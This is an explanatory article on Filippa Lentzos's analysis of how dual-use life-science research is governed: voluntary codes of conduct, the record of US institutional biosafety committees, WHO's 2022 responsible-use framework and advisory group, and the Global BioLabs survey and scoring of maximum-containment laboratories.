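# Filippa Lentzos on governing dual-use research and the WHO guidance for the life sciences

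## Dual-use research and the limits of codes of conduct

Dual-use research is meant to bring a clear benefit, but someone could also misapply it to do harm. A plant scientist who tests which varieties of wheat resist a common fungus is doing a mild form of it. Breeders and farmers want the results, but the same results show which varieties the fungus would ruin. Nobody would stop such work, because the harm is remote and the benefit is plain.

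Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is the subset of dual-use research whose results someone could misapply, with little change, to cause serious harm. *The dual use of research ethics committees* (Salloch, 2018), a study of German policy, adopts the US government's definition, which covers only research that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant and broad threat to public health, farming, the environment or national security.

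Biosafety measures, such as sealed cabinets, guard against accidental exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. Biosecurity measures, such as freezer locks, guard against the theft, deliberate release or misuse of biological agents, data and knowledge. A laboratory can have good biosafety and poor biosecurity, or the reverse.

The main rule between states is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975. Together with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, it forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use biological weapons, as Nonproliferation eLearning's *The Norm against Biological Weapons* sets out. The BWC has no inspection system.

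Filippa Lentzos trained as a sociologist and worked for a decade at the London School of Economics before moving to King's College London in 2012. King's College London's *Filippa Lentzos* lists her as Reader in Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies. She is also an associate senior researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and a non-resident scholar at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in the United States. She coordinates the non-governmental organisations that follow the BWC and chairs the WHO advisory group on the responsible use of the life sciences. More recently, she became an adviser to the Canadian government, according to King's College London's *King's biosecurity expert appointed to advise Canada*.

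### How codes came into favour

A code of conduct is a written statement of how scientists should behave, usually voluntary and without legal penalties. The idea is older than the policy debate about it. Rappert and Dando's *Challenges in Proposing a Code of Conduct with Dual-Use Perspectives* traces it to 1968, when the magazine New Scientist ran an editorial headed "Wanted – A Code of Conduct".

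Governments took up codes of conduct after negotiations to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) failed. Through the late 1990s, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. On 1 November, weeks after someone had mailed anthrax spores to American newsrooms and senators, President George W. Bush proposed other measures, including a code of ethical conduct for bioscientists. The treaty's review conference broke up that December without agreement. When it resumed a year later, states settled for annual meetings on set topics and chose codes of conduct for 2005.

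By then the idea had many supporters. The British government had included it in a green paper in April 2002. The World Medical Association adopted a declaration on biological weapons that year, and the American Medical Association issued guidelines against the malevolent use of biomedical research in 2004. UNESCO was working on a code, and the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology brought "building blocks" for one to the BWC experts' meeting in June 2005. That December, 87 states agreed in Geneva to encourage voluntary codes. According to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*, they left the details to scientists.

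Lentzos published her study a few months later as an article in the Nonproliferation Review, *Codes of conduct as a tool for managing biorisks* (Lentzos 2006), and as a shorter essay in EMBO Reports, which she signed Filippa Corneliussen. In both, she asks how well voluntary self-governance has worked where bioscientists have already tried it, a question that enthusiasts for codes had mostly overlooked.

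### The recombinant DNA rules as a test case

Codes of conduct aimed at misuse were too new in 2006 to have much of a record, so Lentzos looked at the thirty-year record of the US rules for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms. If institutions had followed those rules well with little policing, that would strengthen the case for codes. Otherwise, supporters of codes would have to explain why less strict rules should work better.

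Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) describes how the regime began. In 1974 a panel of scientists under Paul Berg of Stanford warned that some of the new molecules could be hazardous. The next year, scientists outlined safeguards at a meeting at Asilomar in California, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy backed a bill to make an independent commission the regulator, but it failed after the major scientific organisations rallied against it.

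So each institution polices itself through an institutional biosafety committee. A scientist at an NIH-funded institution who wants to alter the DNA of a laboratory organism generally needs the committee's approval first. The committee must include two people from outside the institution, keep detailed minutes and give them to anyone who asks. Outsiders can therefore partly check the system, by finding out whether a committee exists, who sits on it and whether it records its decisions.

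The oldest evidence Lentzos used is an assessment of biosafety committees that Diana Dutton and John Hochheimer published in Nature in 1982. They treated the committees as an experiment in public participation, which was supposed to stop self-government from becoming a private matter among colleagues. Public participation has remained weak. In May 1987 the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, sent a questionnaire to the chairs of every public- and private-sector committee. *Role of Biosafety Committees* reports a wider mix of scientific disciplines than at the start, though still a lopsided one. Thirty-five years later, Undark found that the committees' community members were often scientists or biosafety experts. Zach Adelman, who chaired the committee at Virginia Tech, doubted that the public role NIH had in mind "is fulfilled anywhere".

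More recent and more damning evidence came from the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. In 2004 its co-founder, Edward Hammond, asked 390 biosafety committees for their minutes. Many institutions declined. Some seemed to have no working committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, then a centre of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting. According to GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005), he graded 218 college and university committees on their replies and concluded that they were not fit to review dual-use research, a task the US government was about to give them. The group later repeated the exercise with 439 committees. Fewer than 5 percent provided what it considered adequate public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety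 oversight, report finds*.

The Sunshine Project was an advocacy group with a case to make, and its grades measured openness. A committee could review experiments carefully even if its university's lawyer resisted outside requests for minutes. NIH and the committees answered at the time that many universities had simply misread the guidelines, which were broad and open to several readings. This explains the refusals fairly well, but it doesn't explain why a committee would never have met. NIH also wrote to all the committees to explain what it expected, and *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004) was one such memorandum.

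Surveys by other researchers have since covered some of what the minutes could not show. In 2002, 2007 and 2010, one group surveyed hundreds of committees. Many of those that replied broke NIH requirements by not training their members, and many did so by approving research through expedited reviews without the full committee. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process for ensuring that relevant experiments reached the committee. These results cover only the committees that chose to answer, so compliance overall was probably worse. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees*, the notice of a Stanford talk based on similar survey data, describes serious ongoing problems.

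Private companies are the other gap in the regime. The guidelines bind an institution because it takes NIH money, so a firm that takes none is free to ignore them. Lentzos's own evidence here is thin. On 27 May 2004 she interviewed the senior director of risk mitigation services at a Californian biotechnology firm, who asked her to withhold the name. One interview can show how one firm sees the rules, but not how many firms follow them. Some firms clearly did set up committees voluntarily, since the congressional auditors had private-sector chairs to write to in 1987. But firms outside the funding system don't have to report to NIH, so nobody could say how common this was. Boston and Cambridge in Massachusetts closed the gap locally by passing laws that require anyone who does recombinant DNA research there to have a committee, whoever pays for the work.

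Jessica Tucker, an NIH official, told Undark that the agency does not audit the committees because it does not see auditing as a funder's role. It does intervene when it learns of problems. Not long after Adelman joined the Virginia Tech committee in 2007, NIH judged that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman became convinced that such committees can be effective if they have a committed chair and the university's support. The Virginia Tech case supports both sides, since self-governance worked there in the end, but after intervention by a funder that could withdraw its money. The arrangement is now under review, and in March 2026 ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, sent NIH comments on a plan to modernise the policy.

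### Three readings of the enthusiasm

Lentzos concluded that voluntary self-governance has real limits as a way to prevent misuse. She offered three possible explanations for why so many governments and scientific bodies still put so much effort into codes of conduct.

The recombinant DNA record is direct evidence against the view that scientists who have agreed on good behaviour need little other regulation, which is one reading of what the backers of codes believed. The recombinant DNA regime had committees, minutes and a funding condition, yet committees still lapsed. A voluntary code with none of these is unlikely to secure more compliance.

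A second reading is that codes were a stop-gap, useful while binding measures were out of reach. Lentzos's evidence doesn't refute this, but it raises the question of what was supposed to replace them, since in 2005 no negotiation on inspections was under way or planned.

Codes of conduct might instead be one part of a package that also includes laws, licences, funding conditions and training. This is the most defensible view of their role, and probably the one most people in the debate would have accepted. Its practical weakness in 2005 was that states had agreed only on the voluntary part of the package.

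Her larger worry, stated in the subtitle of the EMBO Reports essay, was that the debate on codes could be diverting attention from more serious questions. The works she cites towards the end of the longer article suggest which questions she had in mind. They include *Germs*, a book by three New York Times journalists on secret weapons work, Jeanne Guillemin's history of state weapons programmes, and an essay by Mark Wheelis and Malcolm Dando on where biodefence research was heading. All of these deal with the activities of states, and a code for university biologists has little influence on a defence ministry.

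She and two colleagues returned to the point eight years later in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014). They argue that policy on the misuse of synthetic biology rests on a simplified picture of the threat, and that measures based on it are likely to be misdirected. The measures they examine include programmes to educate scientists and make them behave more responsibly.

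### The case for codes as education

The best-known defence of codes of conduct presents them as a way to educate scientists, without claiming that they can police anyone. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, made this case in *The roles of codes of conduct* (2005), just before that year's BWC meetings. It argued that much of a code's value comes from drafting it, because the body writing the code has to consult the people it is for, who then start to think about misuse. The finished code then serves to train students and staff. James Revill and Malcolm Dando made a similar argument in EMBO Reports in 2006, proposing an oath for life scientists, modelled on the Hippocratic oath, chiefly to teach researchers about the dangers of dual-use work.

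Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos cite research from eight countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine, in which practising life scientists knew little about the dual-use risks of their own work or about the BWC. A code might help even scientists who already know about these risks. McGill News' *The Troublesome Ethics of Biosecurity* points out that it could protect whistle-blowers and give a scientist grounds to refuse certain work.

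The Royal Society warned that attempts to list principles for all of science tend to produce "bland and generic statements". It preferred detailed codes for specific fields, with WHO's laboratory biosafety manual as the model. It wanted scientists to consult a code before each new piece of work and at key stages of a project, and thought a code was much less useful if people read it only once, when they signed a contract.

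Figures from the American Society for Microbiology also suggested that hard cases are rare. In 2002 the society's journals received 13,929 manuscripts, and 313 were given special screening because they dealt with dangerous agents. Two of those went on to the full publications board. In the first seven months of 2003 the society screened 262 of 8,557 manuscripts and referred none. If so little research raises serious concern, a light instrument that reaches everyone looks sensible. But as the Royal Society acknowledged, the figures cover only submitted papers, and many experiments never become papers.

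The educational case for codes lacks evidence that they educate. Low awareness is well documented, but it is mostly an assumption that a code raises awareness or changes how scientists act after reading it. Rappert (2007), in *Codes of conduct and biological weapons*, assessed the effort while it was under way and reached a mixed verdict. A Swiss project from 2018 is more informative because it asked the intended users of codes. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports discussions with more than 40 life scientists, most of whom doubted that they needed a formal code but welcomed efforts to raise awareness. The project also compared eight existing codes and found much the same advice in them, which few scientists would object to: know the misuse potential of your work, change the work to reduce the risk, report problems, protect sensitive data, and teach others. The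 Swiss discussions suggest that most of the benefit comes from talking about misuse rather than from the text of a code, which is close to what the Royal Society had said about drafting.

Education also works only on people who would behave well if they knew better. A federal laboratory worker with access to the bacteria and the equipment almost certainly sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Such a person would have learned nothing from a code of conduct, though one might conceivably have prompted a colleague to speak up.

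### How far one regime can stand for codes in general

Lentzos drew a general lesson from a single American case, and there are decent grounds to doubt that it travels.

The recombinant DNA rules are not, strictly, a voluntary code. NIH told institutions in a reminder that compliance is mandatory and that it could suspend or end funding if they did not comply. Wolinetz (2024) testified to the US Senate that the guidelines are guidance, not a regulation or requirement "per se", but that institutions often follow them as seriously as stricter rules because grant terms include them. This mostly strengthens Lentzos's point about compliance. If institutions neglected these rules when their grants were at risk, they have even less reason to follow a code that carries no penalty.

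An incentive that helps sustain the recombinant DNA regime is also weaker for biosecurity, where codes were supposed to help, than for biosafety. An institution that neglects biosafety endangers its own staff and reputation, and Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, argued to Undark that this gives it good reason not to be complacent. But misuse is likely to happen later and somewhere else, at the hands of a stranger.

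Other differences weaken her case. Rappert (2004), in *Towards a Life Sciences Code*, distinguished codes that state aspirations, codes that teach and codes that someone enforces. The committees belong with the last group, so their failures are weak evidence about a text meant only to teach. Missing minutes also don't show that scientists at the bench ignored the containment rules. Some observers see the whole history as a success. *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 article, credits the guidelines with a flexibility that statutes lack and notes that their use spread beyond the institutions obliged to follow them. It adds that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first. Whether that was a benefit depends on what the legislation would have done.

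Salloch reaches Lentzos's conclusion from a German debate, without relying on American committees. Germany's Ethics Council had recommended a law on DURC, while the national academy and the main research funder preferred to extend the work of existing ethics committees. Salloch examined the second plan using the sociology of professions. Society lets a profession govern itself because its members know things that outsiders don't, so that permission extends only as far as their expertise. Physicians and biologists are experts on the science but not on national security, and the people at risk are mostly outside the profession. A profession left to itself also tends to avoid restrictions on research. Salloch therefore wants both professional self-control and legal oversight.

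The American record and the German argument both support the claim that codes are not adequate regulation on their own, but not the broader claim that codes don't work. Whether they are worth having as teaching aids is a separate question, which a study of biosafety committees could not settle. The Royal Society would probably have agreed that codes are not enough on their own, since it placed them within a "web of prevention" that included funders, safety committees and journals. It also wrote from a country where the law already regulated laboratory work with micro-organisms and where a university could dismiss a scientist for breaching the safety rules.

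### The Tianjin guidelines and her later position

The most ambitious code since then began in China. Scholars at Tianjin University first presented a draft in 2015, and China and Pakistan submitted it to the BWC's review conference the following year, according to the National Academies of the United States. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* records that the conference again encouraged voluntary codes, along with management standards and training. The Tianjin group then worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, to revise the draft so that others could accept it. Few projects in this field have stayed in close touch with both the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, as InterAcademy Partnership (2022) notes this one did.

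The result, in 2021, was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists. They set out ten principles, covering subjects such as respect for the law, risk management, education, the publication of results and the role of institutions. Universities, companies and academies can use them as a template for codes in their own fields. This partly answers the Royal Society's complaint about blandness, since people who know the work supply the detail. The problem of 2006 remains, because institutions can choose whether to adopt the guidelines and nobody checks.

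Lentzos accepts codes as one part of regulation. In her later work, she sorts regulation into three modes: legal compulsion, "normative" measures such as codes of practice and transparency, and "mimetic" ones such as standards, examples and education. She argues that all three have to work in harmony. This is the 2006 reading of codes as part of a package, now stated as her own view, and the WHO framework she later helped to prepare also allows for codes on that basis. She still thinks scientists have more to learn, and said in The Biologist's *The experiments we're doing today are riskier than they've ever been* (2022) that bioscientists must do more to understand how others could misuse their work.

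The BWC's members have returned to the subject they dropped in earlier treaty talks. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the conference president's assurance that no issue would be excluded, including compliance, verification and legally binding measures, but they did not expect rapid progress.

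## The WHO framework of 2022 and her part in it

In September 2022, the World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, which advises governments, scientists, funders, journals and companies on how to keep biological research from causing harm. The framework needed no treaty and is not binding. WHO chose not to prescribe specific standards and intended the framework as a starting point from which each country can develop its own rules.

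### Who wrote it

Emmanuelle Tuerlings of WHO's research department prepared the text with support from colleagues, and Canada's foreign ministry helped pay for it. Five working groups of outside experts supplied much of the content. Lentzos was rapporteur, the member who writes up a group's conclusions, for the group on values and principles, which had 13 members and worked from May to September 2021. She was also rapporteur for the group that drew up the glossary and combined the earlier groups' work between October 2021 and January 2022. She was an ordinary member of the group on tools and mechanisms and the group on scenarios, and she attended both consultation meetings in 2021.

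That put her in four of the five groups, but several other people sat on as many, and Malcolm Dando sat on all five. She cannot be credited with the wording. The chapter on values draws directly on an unpublished report by her group, and the group had adapted a list that WHO published in 2021 for human genome editing. WHO then held a three-week public consultation on the draft and sent it to three outside reviewers. Some of the material had already appeared in May in WHO's summary of the consultations, *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022).

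### Three pillars and nine values

WHO uses the term "biorisk management" to cover laboratory biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. Oversight here means any measure, from a law to a training course, that helps prevent the misuse of well-meant research.

Combining biosafety, biosecurity and dual-use oversight is practical because a country with biosafety officers and inspections can build dual-use oversight on them. Many countries would have to start this way. According to WHO, many countries had biosafety laws in 2022, several had biosecurity laws, and few had laws explicitly about dual-use research.

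The framework is also broader than WHO's 2010 guidance, which dealt with infectious agents and toxins. It covers neuroscience, genome editing, synthetic biology and other fields, such as AI, where they overlap with health research. Because it is so broad, it doesn't specify which experiments governments should require approval for. WHO argues that lists of dangerous agents and techniques go out of date quickly, so a flexible system that assesses each risk may work better.

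The framework sets out nine values to guide decisions, among them integrity, fairness, social justice and justice between generations. Each comes with commitments, the most practical of which fall under "responsible stewardship of science". Reviewers from several disciplines should ask whether a project's risks are in proportion to its benefits, whether a less risky study would be just as useful, and whether the scientists should change the design or the plans for publication. Under fairness, institutions should protect both people who report unsafe work and the people they accuse.

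The values can conflict, because openness requires scientists to share their findings while safety may require them to hold something back. WHO accepts that on rare occasions a journal may have to alter a paper or leave part of it out, as long as it tells readers so. It asks decision-makers to weigh the values through an open and accountable process that suits local conditions, but doesn't rank them. That is understandable in a text for WHO's whole membership, but it gives little help to a committee deciding a hard case.

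### Choosing the tools

WHO sorts its tools into ten groups, according to the people who would use them. Governments can pass laws, such as Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which makes any organisation assess the dual-use risks of its research, whoever pays for the work. Private firms therefore cannot escape it as they can the American recombinant DNA rules. In the United Kingdom, organisations that carry out genetic modification must register with the safety regulator and have an internal committee that can refuse permission. Funders can attach conditions to grants. The German Research Foundation, for example, asks the institutions it funds to set up committees that advise on security-relevant research. Training courses, codes of conduct and an international management standard for laboratories are more voluntary.

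WHO lists codes, which it calls "codes of ethics", among the tools for scientists and standard-setting bodies. It values them for raising awareness and setting norms, and cites a Dutch biosecurity code and the Tianjin guidelines as examples. It also thinks voluntary efforts from below need awareness or incentives from above. Lentzos reached a similar conclusion in 2006, that codes need other regulation around them, although by 2022 many others in the field thought so too.

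To compare tools, WHO offers a grid. Each row is a goal and each column is a tool in the hands of a particular actor. The user gives each combination a mark from one ("somewhat effective") to four ("most effective"). WHO's own illustration looks like this, with its plus signs turned into numbers:

| Goal | Code of conduct (scientific societies) | Oversight and reporting rules (governments) | Money for safety and security research (funders) |
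|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Fewer security incidents | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Early detection of incidents | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rapid response to incidents | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fewer chances for malicious misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Exchange of information and learning | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Government rules do better than the code on every goal, but research funding does better than both on rapid response and learning. WHO concludes that a country needs a set of tools that together cover all the goals.

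The marks are only examples, and WHO stresses that real ones would depend on the country, but it gives no method for arriving at them. The lowest mark is "somewhat effective", so the scale can't show that a tool doesn't work. The row for cost and feasibility is blank. If a ministry fills in the grid by guesswork, the results will be no more reliable than the guesses. It would need evidence such as the surveys of American biosafety committees.

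Users are supposed to work through six steps: assess the risks and benefits, settle their values and goals, identify who else is involved, choose tools, put them into practice, and then review the results and adapt. WHO supplies checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and private companies. Governments should ask whether they license and audit laboratories and have an inventory of dual-use research. Scientists should ask whether a different organism or design would make an experiment safer. Companies should ask whether they can verify that a customer is genuine.

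The checklists share much of their wording, and the useful differences are mostly in the questions about risks and tools. Educators, standard-setting bodies and international organisations have no checklist, and WHO encourages them to write their own.

### The DNA synthesis scenario

Seven invented cases show how the framework might work in practice. One concerns companies that make DNA to order. A student and a supervisor at an imaginary university agree on safety rules for their project with the biosafety officer, then buy DNA from the cheapest supplier. That supplier doesn't belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose member companies have voluntarily checked their orders and customers since 2009. The project goes as planned. Five years later, a new student finds the old notes and materials, orders more DNA without asking the supervisor, and moves on to far more dangerous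 work that nobody has reviewed.

WHO sets out the questions each person should have asked. The supervisor has to decide whether an experiment should happen, and who in the laboratory may order DNA or use stored material. The biosafety officer has to notice when the work has changed and reassess the risks, mainly through regular inspections and stock checks. The university decides who may place orders, and it can insist on suppliers that screen. Colleagues who see something odd have to decide whether to report it, and are more likely to do so if they know whom to tell and trust the university to back them.

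Outside the university, the company should find out who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate need, and it might ask for a signature from the supervisor or institution. The government decides whether to make this screening a legal duty or leave it voluntary.

Any of these people might have stopped the second student. But when so many people share responsibility, each of them can assume somebody else has checked, and WHO doesn't say who should answer for the failure when they all do.

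The case also shows the limits of an industry code. WHO reports the consortium's own figure that a fifth of the world's suppliers are not members, so careful firms accept costs that their competitors can avoid. WHO suggests that national laws could close the gap. A university could close part of it sooner with a purchasing rule.

WHO presents Germany as a country with strong rules. Lead scientists there must take a course on risk assessment and the law before they begin genetic engineering, and they can be fined personally. Local authorities inspect laboratories, and they consult a national expert committee before they authorise genetic engineering with pathogens. These measures would probably have caught the second student. But none of the measures WHO describes apply to the company selling the DNA.

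### The WHO advisory group

WHO set up the advisory group that Lentzos chairs to help countries use the framework, and the group first met in January 2024. According to WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, the group makes recommendations on biorisks and new science, identifies gaps and priorities, and advises on WHO's own programme in this area and, if WHO asks, on a mechanism for reporting. It advises WHO and has no authority over laboratories or governments.

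King's College London counts 19 experts in the group, while WHO counts 20 members. King's may have left out the chair, because WHO names 19 people besides her. The members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from any government, although several work for one. At least five of them, including Lentzos, also sat on the working groups behind the framework, so they know the text well but are poorly placed to judge it impartially.

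The group divides its work among four smaller groups, which cover scientific advances, putting biorisk management into operation, education and training, and support for oversight (WHO, 2024). By May 2025 WHO had published reports of five meetings of the full group.

Its most usable product so far is WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), a supplement to the framework. The education group contributed to the supplement, which was published in February 2026 and covers people who get little attention in the framework, such as laboratory managers, young people and scientists in biodefence (research on defending against biological weapons). It urges governments to set aside money for training, especially for front-line researchers and the officials who oversee them.

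The supplement's answer on biodefence bears on Lentzos's old worry that codes for scientists distract from what states do. In it, WHO concedes that the framework does not explicitly refer to biodefence research, but considers its tools equally applicable. The concession is not quite right, because the framework lists biodefence laboratories among the places where risks arise, although it has no checklist for them. The supplement mainly recommends codes of ethics, shared values, and teaching in staff colleges and other academies. These may influence individual scientists, but they give outsiders no new way to find out what a military laboratory is doing.

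WHO has also consulted journals again. Its *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a meeting on 30 September 2025 with major publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Some journals ask authors to declare dual-use risks, send worrying papers to expert reviewers, or refer them to someone more senior. But journals differ in how they define dual-use research, many researchers don't recognise it in their own work, and editors need more expertise in new fields such as AI.

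The participants also saw a weakness in alternative routes to publication, because an author may be able to put a paper online elsewhere after a journal declines it. They concluded that publishers should assess papers in more similar ways and better protect sensitive data and computer code. More consistent standards would help with authors who shop around among journals, but would do little about those who post their papers online themselves.

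### The case for transparency

In May 2024, soon after the advisory group's first in-person meeting, Lentzos published *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management* with Syra Madad, a fellow member who is in charge of preparing New York City's public hospitals for biological emergencies. They stated that their views were their own, not those of WHO or the group. Madad and Lentzos (2024) argue that trust in science needs to be rebuilt after COVID-19, and that this depends on openness about biological risks.

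Under the framework, scientists should work as openly as possible, especially where the dual-use potential is high, and explain each project's purpose, possible benefits and possible harms. People outside the laboratory can then discuss which safeguards the project needs. Funders, publishers and host institutions should help give the public clear and balanced information. Countries should tell each other what has worked and what has gone wrong, and communities that research might affect should have a say in policy.

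Madad and Lentzos also hold that transparency protects against misuse, but they don't draw a necessary distinction between openness about oversight and openness about methods and results. Openness about oversight means telling people who approved a project, what safeguards it has and whether there have been accidents. The American biosafety committees are good evidence for its value, since requests for their minutes exposed the apparently idle ones. Openness about methods and results is harder to defend in every case, because a detailed account of dangerous work could help someone repeat it. "As openly as possible" allows some information to be withheld, but Madad and Lentzos don't explain in the article when it should be.

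They also offer no evidence that disclosure increases trust. News of a laboratory accident might well reduce it, at least for a while. Concealing an accident would probably do more damage if it came out later, which is perhaps the better reason to accept their conclusion.

### Obligation, money and uptake

The framework may change very little, because countries do not have to follow it and it comes with no funding. WHO's own findings partly support this objection. WHO describes the shortage of national laws and guidelines as a core problem, and it found that many earlier education projects were hard to sustain, often for lack of funds.

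The history isn't encouraging either. WHO issued its first guidance on responsible life sciences research in 2010 and held consultations in 2012 and 2013. Critics said in 2014 that it lacked the will and the resources to lead. With the framework and the advisory group, WHO has reasonably answered the criticism about its will, but in 2022 it still described a chronic and widespread lack of awareness among scientists.

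Uptake since then has mostly consisted of meetings and training. In December 2024, WHO introduced the framework to 66 laboratory scientists and experts in India at an online meeting (WHO, *Harnessing innovation and fostering responsible use of life sciences*, 2025). InterAcademy Partnership has announced a standalone WHO course in several languages (*New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*). Officials, academics and companies met at a workshop in Kuala Lumpur to strengthen Malaysia's governance of DURC (WHO, *Malaysia advances responsible use of life sciences through national RULS workshop*, 2026).

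WHO has also piloted the framework in Uganda. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use* attributes the exercise to the convergence of biology, biotechnology and AI, which promises better diagnosis and treatment but also creates risks of misuse and accidents. A pilot may be more informative than a workshop because it can show which parts of the framework a health ministry can carry out.

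All this is evidence that WHO is spreading the framework and that some governments are interested, but not yet that a country has passed a law, a funder has turned down a project or a laboratory has changed an experiment because of it. In February 2026, more than three years after publishing the framework, WHO still described its tool for evaluating implementation as forthcoming.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that some of the obligations already exist. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have effective laws against the spread of biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Members of the BWC also have duties under that treaty. WHO's checklists could save officials a lot of time in turning these duties into rules for laboratories. The checklists also refer to the "joint external evaluations" in which outside experts assess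 a country's readiness for health emergencies, including its biosafety and biosecurity. But those evaluations are voluntary, and Resolution 1540 is aimed at weapons, so neither puts much pressure on a government to oversee well-meant research. In addition to global guidance, Lentzos argues for action by smaller groups of states.

The United States, long WHO's largest funder, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave a year later, and WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The effect on this programme is unclear. The framework had Canadian funding, the American members of the advisory group sit as individuals, and both the supplement and the news of the Malaysian workshop came out after the departure date. WHO may also have lost influence over the United States, whose funding rules shape much of the world's biological research.

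WHO promised to review the framework three to five years after publication, so by September 2027 at the latest. A good first step would be to count the countries that now have laws on dual-use research, since WHO noted in 2022 that few had them.

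## Oversight of high-risk pathogen research

Lentzos's most pointed criticism of present oversight concerns the small share of biological research that could start an epidemic. She told The Biologist in 2022 that she worries more about laboratory accidents and other unintended consequences of research than about biological weapons, which she doesn't lose sleep over.

### What she means by risky research

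Her examples in that interview were work with very dangerous pathogens, viruses that scientists modify to spread by themselves, and searches for animal viruses that might jump to people. *How to Avoid Human-Made Pandemics*, her slides for a January 2025 lecture, gives a more exact definition. Research has "pandemic risks" if it involves a pathogen known to be capable of causing a pandemic, modifies another pathogen in ways likely to make it capable of causing one, or involves a pathogen whose characteristics are still unknown. The definition is wide because almost any newly discovered virus would qualify at first. It overlaps with DURC but also covers work whose main danger is an accident.

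Lentzos mainly objects that scientists largely judge the risks of their own work. They are competent in their field, she said, but most have no training in security, ethics or risk, and people tend to see familiar things as less dangerous. Scientists' careers depend on grants and papers, so they gain nothing by slowing down to consult outsiders. Culture also matters, because staff in a very authoritarian country may be afraid to report mistakes that their laboratory could learn from.

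In 2022 Lentzos wanted the new laboratories in Asia to meet the standards of Western ones, and every journal article to include a section on how others could misuse the research. She did not think more regulation was necessarily the answer then, but her later work puts more weight on law.

### Counting the laboratories

Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz, who runs the biodefence programme at George Mason University, started the Global BioLabs project in May 2021. They began with laboratories at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest level of containment. These laboratories handle lethal, contagious pathogens for which there are few or no effective treatments, such as Ebola virus.

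Countries define maximum containment differently, so the team used the criteria in WHO's laboratory biosafety manual. It collected laboratory names from earlier studies, searched institutions' websites and the scientific literature, contacted the laboratories and asked an international group of experts to review the results.

In 2021 the team found 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries, including some that were planned or under construction. By early 2023 there were 69 in 27 countries, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*. Of these, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Nine countries had announced 12 new laboratories since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly in Asia. Much of the growth was therefore in planned laboratories, some of which may never open. About three-quarters of the laboratories with a known location are in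 urban areas, where an accidental release could do more damage.

The team also found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", the next level down with extra precautions. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to make potential pandemic pathogens more transmissible. No international guidance defines the extra precautions, and there is little or no research on whether they are adequate. BWC members have to declare BSL-4 laboratories in their annual reports under the treaty, but not BSL-3+ laboratories. The BSL-3+ count is also less reliable than the BSL-4 count because it depends on what each laboratory calls itself.

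### Scoring the rules

For the 2023 edition, the team scored all 27 countries on 41 measures, worth 48 points in total. A country earns most of its points for having a public law or regulation on a subject, such as staff training, incident reporting or physical security. Guidance documents generally don't count. A selection of the results shows how uneven the rules are:

| Country | Biosafety (of 20) | Biosecurity (of 18) | Dual-use research (of 10) | Total (of 48) |
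|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 20 | 17 | 9 | 46 |
| United States | 19 | 18 | 5 | 42 |
| United Kingdom | 18 | 17 | 5 | 40 |
| France | 19 | 18 | 1 | 38 |
| China | 18 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| Germany | 19 | 9 | 4 | 32 |
| India | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

Of the 27 countries, 21 scored high on biosafety and 12 on biosecurity, but only Canada scored high on dual-use research. That result partly reflects how the team weighted the scale. A national law on dual-use research earns four points, a national oversight body three, and review by funding agencies two. A country that relies on funders can therefore get no more than five out of ten, which is what the United Kingdom and the United States got. The weighting is defensible because the recombinant DNA rules leave a gap for private firms.

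The scores don't show a trend because the project changed what it measured. In 2021 it relied on the Global Health Security Index, produced by an American non-profit organisation. SciTechDaily reported that only about a quarter of the countries with BSL-4 laboratories scored high on the index for biosafety and biosecurity. The team's own scorecard measures different things, so the better results of 2023 are not evidence of progress. The project's 2022 update, George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022), reported that three of 26 countries had national policies on dual-use oversight. In 2023 the team asked about laws instead, and only Canada had one, so oversight did not necessarily get worse.

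The team warned that a high score means only that a country has rules, not that inspectors enforce them or that laboratories comply. The United States scored 19 out of 20 for biosafety, although many of its biosafety committees have neglected their duties. The scores can also miss good practice, because a laboratory may do much more than the law requires. China got no credit for voluntary measures on dual-use research, even though the Tianjin guidelines, which the team recommends to other countries, began there.

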